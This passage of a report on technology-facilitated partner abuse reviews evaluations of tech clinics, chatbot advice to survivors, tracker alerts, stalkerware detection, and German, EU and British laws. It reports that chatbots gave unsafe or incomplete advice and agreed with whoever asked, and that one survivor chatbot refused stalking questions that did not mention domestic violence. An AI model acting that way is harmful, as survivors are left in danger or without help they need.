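In six months, Havron and colleagues saw 44 clients, all but one of them women, who brought 105 devices. The team found at least one problem for 23 clients and none for 19. It could not explain the worries of the other two, even after further research.

| Problem found | Clients |
|---|---|
| A password the abuser knew or could guess | 14 |
| An account open on a device that was his or that she didn't recognise | 12 |
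| A phone plan that he shared or paid for | 4 |
| Possible spyware | 3 |
| A tablet with its built-in restrictions removed | 1 |

Account access was far more common than spyware, as in the German survey of support services. The scanner flagged 79 apps, but 18 were unrelated to abuse and the clients already knew about 60 of the others. The one they did not know about controlled a home camera system. The team found the other two cases of possible spyware, both browser extensions, by hand.

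This should not reassure a woman who still lives with her abuser. Only one of the 44 did, and most of the others had replaced or reset their devices since leaving, which usually removes spyware.

Some clients had already tried to lock their abusers out and had failed without knowing why. Three kept all their passwords in files that their phones copied to online accounts the abusers could probably open. Several had emailed themselves new passwords through accounts the abusers may have been reading. General advice to change passwords would not have helped these clients, which is probably the strongest argument for having a person look at all of a client's accounts.

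A problem found in this way, such as a guessable password, shows how an abuser could have got in, but not that he did. Many people in happy marriages have passwords their spouse could guess, so a check of 44 people with no abusive partner would probably find many of the same weaknesses.

Freed and colleagues studied recordings of 33 visits by 31 survivors in the same field trial, so these clients should not be added to the 44. Clients often said they had been "hacked", which could mean many things, and advisers had to find out what had happened. Clients readily handed over their devices and treated the advisers as experts on matters the advisers weren't trained in, such as how to document evidence for a court case.

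A survivor may be too frightened to take in a technically correct explanation. Ramjit, Dolci and colleagues (2024) analysed transcripts of sessions at one clinic, identified five patterns in how stress reactions affect a session, and designed a new protocol around them.

### Whether clients are safer afterwards

None of these evaluations measured abuse after the visit, and none had a control group.

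| Evaluation | Coverage | What the researchers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Havron and colleagues, New York | 44 clients | Problems found, and questions left over from the visit |
| Freed and colleagues, New York | 31 clients from the same trial | Clients' reactions during the visit |
| Ramjit and colleagues | Transcripts from one clinic | Stress reactions during sessions |
| Frauenhauskoordinierung, Germany | 64 consultations | Feedback from shelter staff |

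Havron and colleagues heard of no client who suffered retaliation because of a visit, but they relied on the centres' managers to tell them, and a client who stopped coming might not have told anyone. They leave it to later research to establish whether visits reduce unwanted access to accounts. One research team calls this kind of access *intimate partner infiltration*. Their paper, *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025), credits clinics in New York, Madison, Seattle and Berkeley with "proven efficacy". The evaluations above show that trained advisers find things that clients had missed, which is valuable, but they do not support a claim that strong.

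Researchers in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have run randomised trials of online safety-planning tools. One such tool is myPlan, an app that asks a woman about her relationship, the danger she is in and her priorities, then suggests a plan. The trials assigned women either to a tool of this kind or to a simpler website. Broadly, women in both groups tended to do better over the following months, and the differences between the groups were small or confined to some participants.

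These tools do not check devices, so the results provide little direct evidence about clinics. But they show why a control group matters. People often seek help when things are at their worst, and many later leave their partners, so their lives may improve with or without the help. A clinic that only compared its clients before and after a visit would probably look more effective than it is.

A fair test of a tech clinic seems possible. A clinic with more referrals than appointments could use a lottery to decide which of the less urgent referrals get one, then count unfamiliar sign-ins in both groups three months later. Anyone in immediate danger would have to be seen at once, so the result would cover only the less urgent cases.

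### Advice by phone to German shelters

In the German project, two technical advisers answered questions from shelter staff by phone, email and occasionally video, and staff could bring a resident into the call. They held 64 consultations between October 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 42% involved clear signs that someone was being monitored, and 38% involved a suspicion or a precaution. Most of the rest were general questions. Location came up in 80% of the consultations and the monitoring of communications in 55%.

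Google and Apple accounts were the most common technical topic in the consultations. Stalkerware came up in a quarter of them, although Frauenhauskoordinierung writes that abusers rarely use it against women already in shelters. This share is a better measure of how much people worry about stalkerware than of how often they encounter it.

The project provided only 64 consultations in 21 months, about three a month, even though it grew from six shelters to 21 to find more cases. One encouraging reason is that staff who had taken training courses needed less help. But the service was available for only two hours a week, some consultations fell through because nobody could find a time, and the staff most nervous about technology tended not to call. Schaller thinks such a service should be available throughout office hours, since a quick answer can decide whether a woman has to move again.

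Staff found the advice useful, mainly for checking their own judgement. The project did not collect systematic feedback from survivors. A 2024 survey of roughly 350 counsellors in Germany shows a need for such advice. In the survey, 61% felt very confident about changing and protecting passwords, but only 18% about securing evidence and 4% about finding and removing spyware.

Expertise is also easy to lose. A shelter in Konstanz had a staff member with paid hours for digital safety, but she left after the funding ended in March 2023. She had warned residents about risks that checking the phone alone would miss. In one 2023 killing, the man had located the woman through a shop's loyalty card.

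Refuge keeps this expertise in a permanent team that can support someone for months or years. Pickering, who leads the team, says in an interview for the German report that nine in ten of its clients also have a shelter worker handling housing, legal advice and the wider safety plan. Pickering also describes unregulated companies that can charge thousands of pounds to search homes and cars for hidden devices, then write reports that the police won't accept.

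### What chatbots tell survivors

Most survivors will never visit a tech clinic. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison, so they tested what a survivor would learn from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ruth and Aimee.

The researchers collected 1,183 questions, kept the 385 that concerned partner abuse and asked for technical help, and sampled 193 of those to cover every type and means of abuse on their list. They then set aside 54 that an abuser might have asked, leaving 139. Experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions and 43 answers from each of the three other chatbots, for a total of 268. The experts checked each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety against about three trusted sources, such as guidance from support organisations.

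The experts judged 86% of the answers imperfect, meaning inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 81%, for answers that were "ineffective, inaccurate, or incomplete". Prakash and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the second description doesn't mention safety. If that is the reason, about 13 of the 268 answers were accurate and complete but unsafe.

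Both figures make most of the answers sound worse than they were, because an answer that left out one important point counted as imperfect. Most answers were at least partly complete. The safety result is more troubling, because 60% of the answers lacked a critical warning. Across the four chatbots, the experts noted 88 failures to warn survivors against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 failures to warn that making changes could lead to escalation.

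Some of the advice was wrong. In 21 cases a chatbot suggested using a VPN, which hides an internet address, against spyware, account takeover or online harassment, but a VPN stops none of these. Other answers recommended changing passwords to deal with an ex-partner who had posted a sexual video, or securing the home wifi against someone who lived in the home. Ten answers listed static on the line, pop-ups or odd texts as signs of spyware, but the researchers have not found these signs reliable in their own clinic work. A survivor who relies on them could throw away a phone that has no spyware, or keep using a monitored phone because it shows none of the signs.

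The survivor services did no better than the general chatbots overall. Experts rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share, and 54% of GPT-4o's, the lowest. Ruth had the highest share of inaccurate answers, at 62%, but did better than Claude on safety.

Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced technology-facilitated abuse to rate five of the answers each. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. They rated Aimee highest for confidence and ease, although the experts had found its answers unsafe most often. Answers that the experts considered perfect did not get significantly better ratings, but the comparison included only 22 of them. Survivors know things about their own lives that experts don't, but they can't easily notice when an answer leaves out a warning.

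Participants' comments raised fear of escalation as an obstacle 72 times. One participant pointed out that getting her own phone plan would be hard while her spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted one. Another 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, and 41 of these were about Ruth, which put a standard introduction before every answer. This is a difficulty for developers, because adding a missing warning makes the answer longer.

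Every question came with an introduction from the survivor, which may have made the chatbots look better than they are, because the general models often neglected safety in early trials with simpler wording. But each chatbot had only one attempt and could not ask questions. A human adviser would first want to know whether the abuser lives in the home and can see the phone.

### Search engines, forums and newer chatbots

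In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared advice on 2,797 questions. The questions came from ten years of posts on r/Stalking, a Reddit forum, so not all of them concerned a partner. The sources of advice were the first page of Google results for each question, the replies people had received on the forum, and the answers five chatbots gave in September 2025 to a sample of 50 questions. Three of the chatbots were general ones, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two were Ruth and HopeChat, both meant for survivors.

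Experts checked a smaller set of material for accuracy. They labelled advice damaging if it could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as advice to block the abuser or reset a phone immediately.

| | Google pages | Reddit threads | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 236 | 30 | 250 |
| Correct and complete | 7.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Contained damaging advice | 17.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |

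The differences in damaging advice are too small to rank the sources, and the figure for Reddit comes from only four threads. The columns also count different things, because the researchers dropped irrelevant pages and threads but kept every chatbot answer. Counting by question is fairer to the chatbots. At least one relevant search result contained damaging advice for 11 of the 50 questions (22%), which is about the same as the chance of getting damaging advice from a single chatbot answer.

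The sources differed much more in how easy the advice was to follow. Only 11% of relevant web pages and 1% of relevant threads gave concrete steps, while the general chatbots gave them in 46% to 88% of their answers, depending on the chatbot. Clear steps help survivors follow good advice, but they also make it easier for bad advice to do harm. GPT-5, Claude and Ruth all suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without addressing what renewed contact might lead to. Claude began its answer to one question about hidden cameras and trackers by raising the possibility of a mental health condition, something abusers often tell survivors they have.

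Chatbots built for survivors again did not always give safer answers. Ruth did not take risk into account in 44% of its answers, more than any other system. HopeChat gave unsafe advice less often, partly because it gave little specific advice, and it declined to answer questions about stalking that did not mention domestic violence.

The drop from 60% of answers without a critical warning in the earlier test to 19.6% damaging answers in this one does not show that chatbots have improved, because the two measures are too different. Prakash and colleagues counted missing warnings, while Tabassum and colleagues counted harmful recommendations. Models released since September 2025 may well do better. Neither test allowed a conversation, and the most useful improvement would be for chatbots to ask about the abuser's access before suggesting anything.

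### Noticing that an abuser uses AI

If a clinic finds that a partner's computer is signed in to a survivor's messages and helps her end that access safely, it has also dealt with any AI summaries of the messages, even though its checks can't show whether he made any.

AI matters more to a clinic when an abuser writes with it. If he has sent the survivor's employer a clinical-looking report, or a court has seen messages she never wrote, no change to her phone will help. She needs the originals, the phone company's records and a lawyer who knows that fluent documents are now easy to produce. It also matters if he confronts her with a chatbot's verdict, as jessmaeve's partner did. An adviser can explain that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking, which may help her more than a scan.

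The New York questionnaire was designed to need updating only when technology creates a broad new kind of threat. A few questions would probably cover local language models. An adviser could ask a survivor whether her abuser has shown anyone an "analysis" of her, whether people have received messages or calls in her name that she did not make, and whether his own messages suddenly became longer or more frequent. If clinics recorded the answers in the same way, with rough dates and weekly message counts, researchers would have the figures on AI-assisted abuse that surveys now lack.

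Mentioning local language models to a client also risks raising a fear that nobody can settle. Many of the 19 New York clients with no detected problem left visibly relieved. An adviser can tell a client that a scan found nothing on her phone, but no check of her devices can rule out that her former partner uses a model. It therefore makes sense to ask what he has done and to mention models only when there is a reason to.

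### A local model on the survivor's side

A survivor could also run a model at home, so that no company would hold her questions and her partner would have no chatbot account to open. But the conversation would be on her own computer, which he may be able to use, and she might have to explain the program and its large model file. Monitoring software could capture what she types before it reaches the model. Frauenhauskoordinierung notes that in heterosexual couples the man often sets up the household's devices, so the model might be running on a machine he controls. A library computer or a phone borrowed from a clinic would protect her better, even if she used an ordinary hosted chatbot on it.

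Local models make more sense for organisations that help survivors than for survivors themselves. A shelter or legal clinic could use one to put hundreds of threatening messages in date order, or to translate them, without sending them to a company. Tabassum and colleagues did something similar when they used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model they ran themselves, to turn survivors' posts into short questions. In a check of 40 posts, the questions for 35 were faithful to the post, clear on their own and something the writer wanted to know. That is good enough for research, but someone would still have to check every entry prepared for a court against the original message, because one invented threat could discredit the real ones.

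Giving advice is harder, and neither study tested a model small enough for a home computer on that task. Prakash and colleagues suggest giving a model a vetted collection of material to draw on, or training it further on answers that experts have corrected. An organisation could do both with an open-weight model on its own machines. Prakash and colleagues have published their questions, ratings and explanations as a starting point, but warn that the flawed answers need correcting first.

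Software on the survivor's phone might also collect evidence for her. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* is a feasibility study of a tool that would detect when someone else is using a phone and what they do on it. If it works, it could give her a dated record of this use, which many survivors lack. But an abuser who installed the tool on her phone would have a record of when she lent the phone to a friend.

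## Tests of phone, platform and legal protections

Few survivors have a trained adviser to check their devices. Most depend on what their phone can detect, what platforms will remove and what they can prove in court. Researchers have found in tests that some of these protections do a narrow job well, such as spotting a known app. Others have no published tests. No study seems to show that any of them reduces abuse, because nobody has compared survivors who had a protection with similar survivors who did not.

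The table sorts the main measures by evidence and gives the likely effect of a local model on each.

| Measure | Evidence | Does a local model weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unfamiliar sign-ins and linked devices | Works technically | No |
| Apple's Safety Check | Untested | No |
| Alerts for unknown trackers | Work technically on iPhones, less reliable on Android phones | No |
| Hidden-device detectors | Mostly fail in tests | No |
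| Stalkerware detection | Works technically, with large gaps between products | No |
| App-store and advertising bans | Partly effective, since sellers moved elsewhere | Barely |
| Matching known intimate images | Works technically for copies of a known image | Yes, if the abuser can generate new images |
| Legal duty to remove intimate images | Untested | Only by adding images to report |
| Action against stalkerware makers | Closed some products, effect on abuse unknown | No |
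| New criminal offences | Untested | Only by making proof harder |
| Logs and suspensions by AI companies | Untested | Yes, completely |

### Sign-ins and shared data

Many accounts have a page that lists the devices signed in to them. WhatsApp and Signal list linked computers, and Google and Apple list phones, tablets and laptops. The owner can remove a device from the list, which ends its access until someone signs in on it again.

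This check is suited to the kind of abuse that services hear about most. Advisers at the New York clinic found unexpected sign-ins this way, which is good evidence that the lists reveal real access. However, no study seems to have measured how often the lists miss a device.

The lists show which devices are signed in, but not who is using them. If an abuser picks up a survivor's unlocked phone, the list shows only her phone. She would recognize the shared laptop in the earlier example, because she signed in on it herself. Removing a device achieves little if the abuser knows the password.

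Apple's Safety Check combines several such checks on iPhones running iOS 16 or later. The Hotline's *Apple Safety Check; How It Works* explains that a user can see what information the phone shares and with whom, then reset permissions. According to International Business Times, an emergency reset also turns off location sharing, limits messages to the phone in the user's hand and signs out of iCloud, Apple's online storage, on all other devices.

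No published study seems to have tested whether survivors find unwanted access with Safety Check, or what happens after they use it. Nearly 1,000 people told the Hotline in 2022 that they had experienced online abuse or harassment, which shows a need for such a tool but is not evidence that Safety Check meets it. Safety Check does not cover accounts with other companies or a phone plan that the abuser pays for. A survivor can use it to review what she shares without changing anything. This usually fits a safety plan better than the emergency reset, which cuts off everything at once, so an abuser will probably notice.

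A local model does not weaken these protections, because an abuser still has to obtain a survivor's messages before any software can read them. But signing him out of an account does not recover messages he has already copied, and he can go on searching or summarising them for years.

### Alerts for unknown trackers

A Bluetooth tracker such as Apple's AirTag is a coin-sized device for finding lost keys or bags. Other people's phones detect its radio signal and pass its location on to its owner. A phone can warn its user if it keeps detecting the same unfamiliar tracker in different places.

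Gerhardt and Fassl (2025) report the clearest test of these warnings in *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*. They gave 25 iPhone users and 25 Android users an AirTag to carry and made sure that each phone could show the alert. All the iPhone users received the alert, but only 14 of the Android users did. With so few people, the true Android rate could be from about 35% to 75%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two systems.

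Rates in daily life are probably lower. In an earlier trial with colleagues, Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (*Will Our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, 2024) found that people had often switched off settings the alerts need, and most did not know it.

Most alerts arrived after the person had reached home. Gerhardt and Fassl explain that the delay is deliberate, because people pass many trackers every day and an earlier warning would often be false. The delay lets a stalker learn an address before the person knows about the tracker. This matters little if a survivor lives with the abuser, who already knows the address, but it could be very dangerous on the day she moves to a shelter. Staff would do better to check bags and cars before she arrives than to wait for an alert.

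A warning also has to make sense to the person who reads it. In *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues had 19 people carry a disguised AirTag. The participants thought the study was about activity tracking. Many disregarded the warning entirely. Its title, "AirTag Found Moving With You", does not mention stalking. One participant suggested switching the phone off, which does not stop a tracker. When the researchers then hid a tracker in a car boot and asked participants to find it, many struggled to hear its chirp.

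People may ignore anti-stalking features even when they expect to be tracked. In *Stop Following Me!*, Turk and Hutchings (2023) studied a student society whose members hunt each other in a term-long game. The players had agreed to be tracked and had a reason to find the trackers, yet they rarely used the features. In a separate test in February 2023, an iPhone took 5 hours and 41 minutes to warn its owner about an AirTag. Google has since added alerts to Android, and the 2025 results are better, but the two tests are too different to show how large the improvement is.

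*AirCatch* (2026) found that AirGuard, an app that researchers developed, consistently warned people about trackers sooner than Apple's and Google's own alerts did. The same tests included trackers built to be hard to notice, and in some cases every system missed them or warned only after a long delay.

Better engineering cannot close every gap. Turk and Hutchings note that a tracker hidden in a stolen bicycle behaves exactly like one that a stalker has hidden in a car. An alert that warns a survivor also warns a thief, so a company has to decide whether preventing stalking or recovering stolen property matters more.

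A language model has no bearing on these alerts, because the phone responds to a radio signal.

### Searching a room or a car

Survivors can also buy devices or download apps marketed for finding hidden cameras, microphones and trackers. In *Sneaky Spy Devices and Defective Detectors*, Ceccio, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) tested one hardware detector and 11 apps against 11 spy devices in a laboratory and found the detectors almost useless.

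Most of the apps rely on the phone's magnetic sensor. They reacted clearly only when the phone was within two centimetres of a device, but almost always displayed some warning about high radiation. Only two showed any consistent pattern, and their readings changed by at most two units out of about 150, which few people would notice. The hardware detector had a lens finder that flagged many harmless shiny objects and a magnetic sensor that worked within about an inch. Its radio scanner responded to spy devices, but moving the detector slightly also changed the reading.

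The researchers tested only one of the 148 hardware detectors in their catalogue, although 40 of those looked nearly identical. They also tried two prototypes from university laboratories. Both detected a test camera, but one needed tuning to the room and the other raised many false alarms.

*Usability Determines Safety for At-Risk Users* (Polamarasetty, Tanczer and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 detection tools with 34 people, who used them to search rooms for hidden devices. Tools that listed the devices they had found and gave clear next steps did better than tools that only showed signal strength, even when they sensed far less. Participants missed 58.8% of the hidden devices with a detector and 66.7% without one, according to Digital Camera World's *Hidden camera detectors miss nearly 60% of cameras*. Some participants searched the same spot repeatedly after a false alarm, and others blamed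 themselves when a tool failed.

Better tools may be coming. Digital Camera World describes SweepLED, a small array of lights that a Korean research institute built for about $7. It works with a phone's camera and an AI model, and was 94% accurate in its developers' study. Help Net Security's *GPS tracker detection made easy with off-the-shelf hardware* describes a method for finding trackers that send data over the mobile network. The method's developers are exploring a partnership with a clinic for survivors. Neither source shows how well these tools work for a frightened person using them at home.

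Local models make hidden microphones more useful to abusers without making them harder to find. An abuser who records a home for a week ends up with more sound than he is likely to listen to, but a local model can transcribe and summarise it. This makes it more serious that survivors still lack a reliable way to find the devices.

### Stalkerware detection

Security software can recognise many stalkerware apps once they are on a phone. For AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), a testing company bought licences for 17 popular stalkerware apps, installed each on an Android phone and then ran 13 security products. The detection rates were:

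| Apps detected, out of 17 | Share | Number of products |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 1 |
| 16 | 94% | 4 |
| 15 | 88% | 3 |
| 14 | 82% | 2 |
| 9 to 11 | 53–65% | 3 |

Malwarebytes found all 17 stalkerware apps in the test. Google Play Protect, which comes with most Android phones, found nine. EFF, the digital rights group that helped commission the test, was not surprised, because sellers prepare for the protection that most phones already have. A clean result from the built-in scanner is therefore weak evidence that a survivor's phone is free of stalkerware.

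The results also go out of date. According to EFF, G Data was the only product with a perfect score in the 2021 test, but in 2025 it found 65% of the apps. Detection improved overall. The runners-up found 80% to 85% of the apps in 2021, and four products found 94% in 2025.

AV-Comparatives notes that when they found a monitoring app, most products showed a vague message such as "Threat detected", which does not tell a survivor that someone may be reading her messages. None removed the app automatically, which is right, because the abuser would notice. But most recommended removing it immediately, and only Kaspersky's product warned that the abuser might notice. All showed the alert on the phone, where an abuser monitoring the screen could see it.

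The test covered a small part of partner abuse. It did not include dual-use apps, iPhones or signed-in accounts, which make up far more of the cases that services see. The best product could give a survivor a perfect result while her former partner reads her chats on a linked computer.

A local model does not change detection. It might help an abuser who is stuck on a technical step, but he still needs physical access to the phone.

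### Bans by app stores and advertisers

Google banned stalkerware from its Play Store in October 2020 and banned advertisements for it the same year. The store ban changed how developers describe their apps, since the later survey of Android stores found none that openly promoted partner abuse. Stalkerware is still sold, and AV-Comparatives writes that most buyers now download it directly from the seller's website.

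*Thwart Me If You Can* analysed 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware collected up to December 2022, and 79% of them first appeared after 2020. This shows that sellers were still active without access to the store. It does not prove that the store's ban failed, because sellers release many versions of one product and researchers may have collected more samples in later years.

The same study tested whether changes to Android had hindered these apps. Android 11, for example, restricted access to phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples built for that version or a later one could still log calls. The study found widespread signs that sellers had adapted to the restrictions and little sign that their apps had lost abilities. It was finished before Android 14, whose stricter controls the researchers expect to matter more.

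Some questionable apps also remain on Google Play. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared the servers that parental-control apps contact with a list of servers linked to stalkerware. Eight of 20 apps from outside the store matched, as did four on Google Play. The results depend on which servers are on the list, and at least one of the four is a mainstream family app that many people would call dual-use. The matches therefore reflect the difficulty of defining stalkerware as much as a failure to enforce the store's rules against it.

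Physical spy devices face fewer barriers. Ceccio and colleagues found 2,228 such devices on the websites of five large American retailers and studied 163 of them. Sellers advertised 29% for covert surveillance, and several explicitly for spying on a partner. Three of the five retailers let other companies sell on their sites, and none of those three prohibited covert spy devices.

The advertising ban covers paid advertisements but not ordinary search results, which often led to sellers' products in the 2024 study of abusers' searches. A language model gives abusers another way to learn that these products exist, but this adds little as long as search engines lead them to the sellers.

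### Removing intimate images

StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, can help survivors stop some intimate images from spreading. It uses the survivor's own device to compute a digital fingerprint of an image and sends only the fingerprint to participating companies such as Meta and TikTok, which can then block uploads that match.

Fingerprint matching works for copies of an image that the survivor has. It cannot help with a picture she has never seen, or on sites that do not take part. Generated images weaken it further, because each new picture has a new fingerprint. It is one of the few platform protections that a model run at home can weaken, although that model makes images, not text.

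In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X and reported them. X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within about a day. After three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 reported as nudity shared without consent. The test was small and covered only one platform, but it suggests that platforms act faster when the law gives them a reason to.

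Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law covers both real and AI-made images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

There seem to be no public figures on how many removal requests platforms have received or how often they meet the deadline. James Strahler was convicted under the same Act's criminal provisions, which took effect a year before the removal rules, so his case doesn't show how well removal works. Civil liberties groups warned before the law passed that it would encourage platforms to delete lawful images, partly because it sets no specific penalty for false reports. An abusive partner could file false reports to have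 a survivor's own photographs removed.

The platform's duty to remove an image applies however the image was made, and running a model at home does not help the abuser keep it online. But the platform is responsible only for identical copies. If the abuser can make a new picture in a minute, the survivor has to find each one and may have to file a new request for it.

### Action against stalkerware makers

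American authorities have pursued sellers of stalkerware as well as its users. In 2021 the FTC banned the company behind one app, and its chief executive, from the surveillance business. The next year TechCrunch linked the same company to another phone-monitoring operation. In December 2025 the FTC refused the executive's request to lift the ban. Criminal convictions of sellers are rare, though one pleaded guilty in 2026.

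Stalkerware can return under another name. AV-Comparatives found that several of the apps it examined were rebranded versions of one product, with the same payment systems or control panel. Closing one brand may therefore do little if the company behind the others keeps running, but a successful case against a shared supplier could close several brands at once.

The market may have shrunk a little. AV-Comparatives tested 20 distinct products in 2020 and in 2021, but 17 in 2025. EFF speculates that attention from regulators and cheap Bluetooth trackers may be causes, and Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) offers the same two explanations. If trackers are a cause, some abusers have only changed tools. A drop of three products in a list chosen by the testers is weak evidence for either explanation. AV-Comparatives also counts several sellers that shut down after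 data breaches.

Enforcement against sellers remains useful even if abusers use language models, because a model does not provide the app, server or customer service that a seller does.

### The EU directive and Germany's draft law

EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires every member state except Denmark to criminalise several kinds of digital abuse by June 2027. Article 5 covers publishing intimate images without consent, including manipulated ones. Article 6 covers using technology to monitor someone's movements and activities repeatedly or continuously without consent, if serious harm is likely. Both articles apply regardless of which software the abuser used.

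The German justice ministry presented a draft law in April 2026 that would carry out much of this. It has a civil part and a criminal part.

In the civil part, a survivor could ask a court to order an online service to:

- name the person behind an account
- preserve the abusive content and hand over a copy
- block the account and remove the content

The criminal part would add an offence of unauthorised surveillance by technical means. It would also punish making or sharing sexual deepfakes, and sharing other damaging deepfakes without a label.

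In its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Frauenrats* (2026), the Deutscher Frauenrat, an umbrella group for some 60 women's organisations, welcomes the surveillance offence, saying it closes a gap that campaigners had pointed out for years. It objects that prosecutors would normally act on the image offence only if the survivor asks them to, which puts the burden on her. It also notes that people who work with survivors want hidden spy apps themselves banned. The draft would punish someone for using such an app, but the apps would still be on sale.

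Frauenhauskoordinierung (2026) focuses on speed. Services keep internet addresses and content for at most about seven days, and sometimes for only 24 hours, while the organisation expects a court order to take months. It wants courts to prioritise these cases and services to meet short deadlines. It opposes making services store everyone's data in advance. The draft law sets fines only for services that fail to name a representative in Germany, so a service that ignored an order to preserve evidence might not be fined.

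The civil part of the draft law excludes email, private messages and closed chat groups, according to Frauenhauskoordinierung. This is the largest gap for partner abuse, because a great deal of the abuse takes place there and a model that writes messages in volume would be most useful to an abuser there. Someone could ask for a former partner's account to be blocked if he posted about her publicly, but not if he sent her 40 private messages a night. For those messages, she would have to rely on older laws, such as those on protection orders, and Frauenhauskoordinierung criticises the draft for not connecting the new law to the older ones.

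The choice of court could also reveal to an abuser roughly where a survivor lives, because her local court would normally handle the case. The draft allows a survivor to keep her location secret, and states could send all such cases to a few courts. Frauenhauskoordinierung supports that.

Running a model at home does not protect an abuser from prosecution for these offences. The draft punishes monitoring a person, whatever tool is used to analyse the results, and making a sexual deepfake, even if nobody posts it. But police would still have to find out about an image that exists only on his computer.

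### British proposals on chatbots

The protections so far deal with the abuser, his accounts or the sellers who supply him. British campaigners also want to impose duties on companies that offer chatbots. McGlynn and colleagues, who reviewed the law up to March 9, 2026, found that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, did not clearly cover every chatbot. They support extending the whole Act to all chatbots and making the regulator's voluntary guidance on violence against women compulsory.

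They also propose a new crime of dangerous deployment of a chatbot. A company or person would commit it by releasing a chatbot that risks serious harm without taking all reasonable steps to prevent it. They compare this with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, which the law punishes even if nobody is hurt. Their other proposals include compulsory risk assessments that cover violence against women, and a right for people to sue chatbot services.

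Nobody can test proposed laws before they are passed, but we can ask whom they would affect. They could put pressure on hosted services, many of which readily answer an abuser's questions. If these services refused more often, kept better records and responded to survivors' complaints, abusers would get less help from ordinary chatbots, which were involved in most of the known cases.

The effect on open-weight models is less certain. A court would have to decide whether publishing a model's weights counts as deploying a chatbot, and what steps were reasonable when the developer can't control the copies. Filtering the training data would do little to stop a model from writing cruel messages. A legal duty could change how developers release future models, but it could not affect copies that people already have. Tighter rules for hosted services might also lead a few abusers to switch to local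 models, though this drawback would be small if most abusers would not go to the trouble.

### Proving who did it

A law against abuse protects a survivor only if she can prove the offence. Researchers who interviewed 19 people providing legal support to survivors in Wisconsin found barriers both before a case reached court and in the courtroom. A survivor has to show that something happened, that it came from a particular device or account, and that the abuser was the person using it. She may be able to show the first two but not the third, because an account in a false name, a sign-in from the home they shared or a tracker with no known owner can allow the abuser to plausibly deny involvement.

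A survivor usually has to collect the evidence herself. Frauenhauskoordinierung calls the current situation in Germany close to catastrophic. Survivors print screenshots and add them to the file, but a printed screenshot is of doubtful value as evidence. Authorities often do not examine the device. The draft law's preservation orders would help with public posts, because the company that holds the content would make the copy, but not with private messages.

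Generated material makes the third step harder in some cases and barely affects it in others. Wyss and colleagues compare four kinds of image-based abuse. A perpetrator who secretly took photographs had to be near the person and might leave fingerprints on a camera or appear on security footage. Making an image from a social media photo leaves neither trace. An extortionist no longer has to chat with the target across several services to obtain a picture, so investigators have fewer accounts to compare. Generation changes very little when someone sends unwanted sexual images to a person's phone, because the traces that best identify the sender come from the sending, not the picture.

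If a man sends threats from a new number, the phone company's records are as useful when a model wrote the threats as when he did. But investigators may lose clues in the wording. A spelling mistake or pet name that only he used can help link an anonymous message to him, and a model can write without either. The survivor may still recognise him from details that only he knew, but a court may want more evidence than that.

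A local model entirely removes only one kind of evidence, the AI company's records. Wyss and colleagues point out that investigators can ask for such records only if they know that the service was involved and whom to ask about, which usually means they already have a suspect. A survivor of partner abuse can often name the suspect from the start, so these records could be worth more in her case than in a case of abuse by a stranger. If he used a local model, police need grounds to search his computer instead. Dated messages on her phone, sign-in records from her accounts and the platform's records of who uploaded an image can help provide those grounds, because they exist whatever he used to write the messages or make the image.
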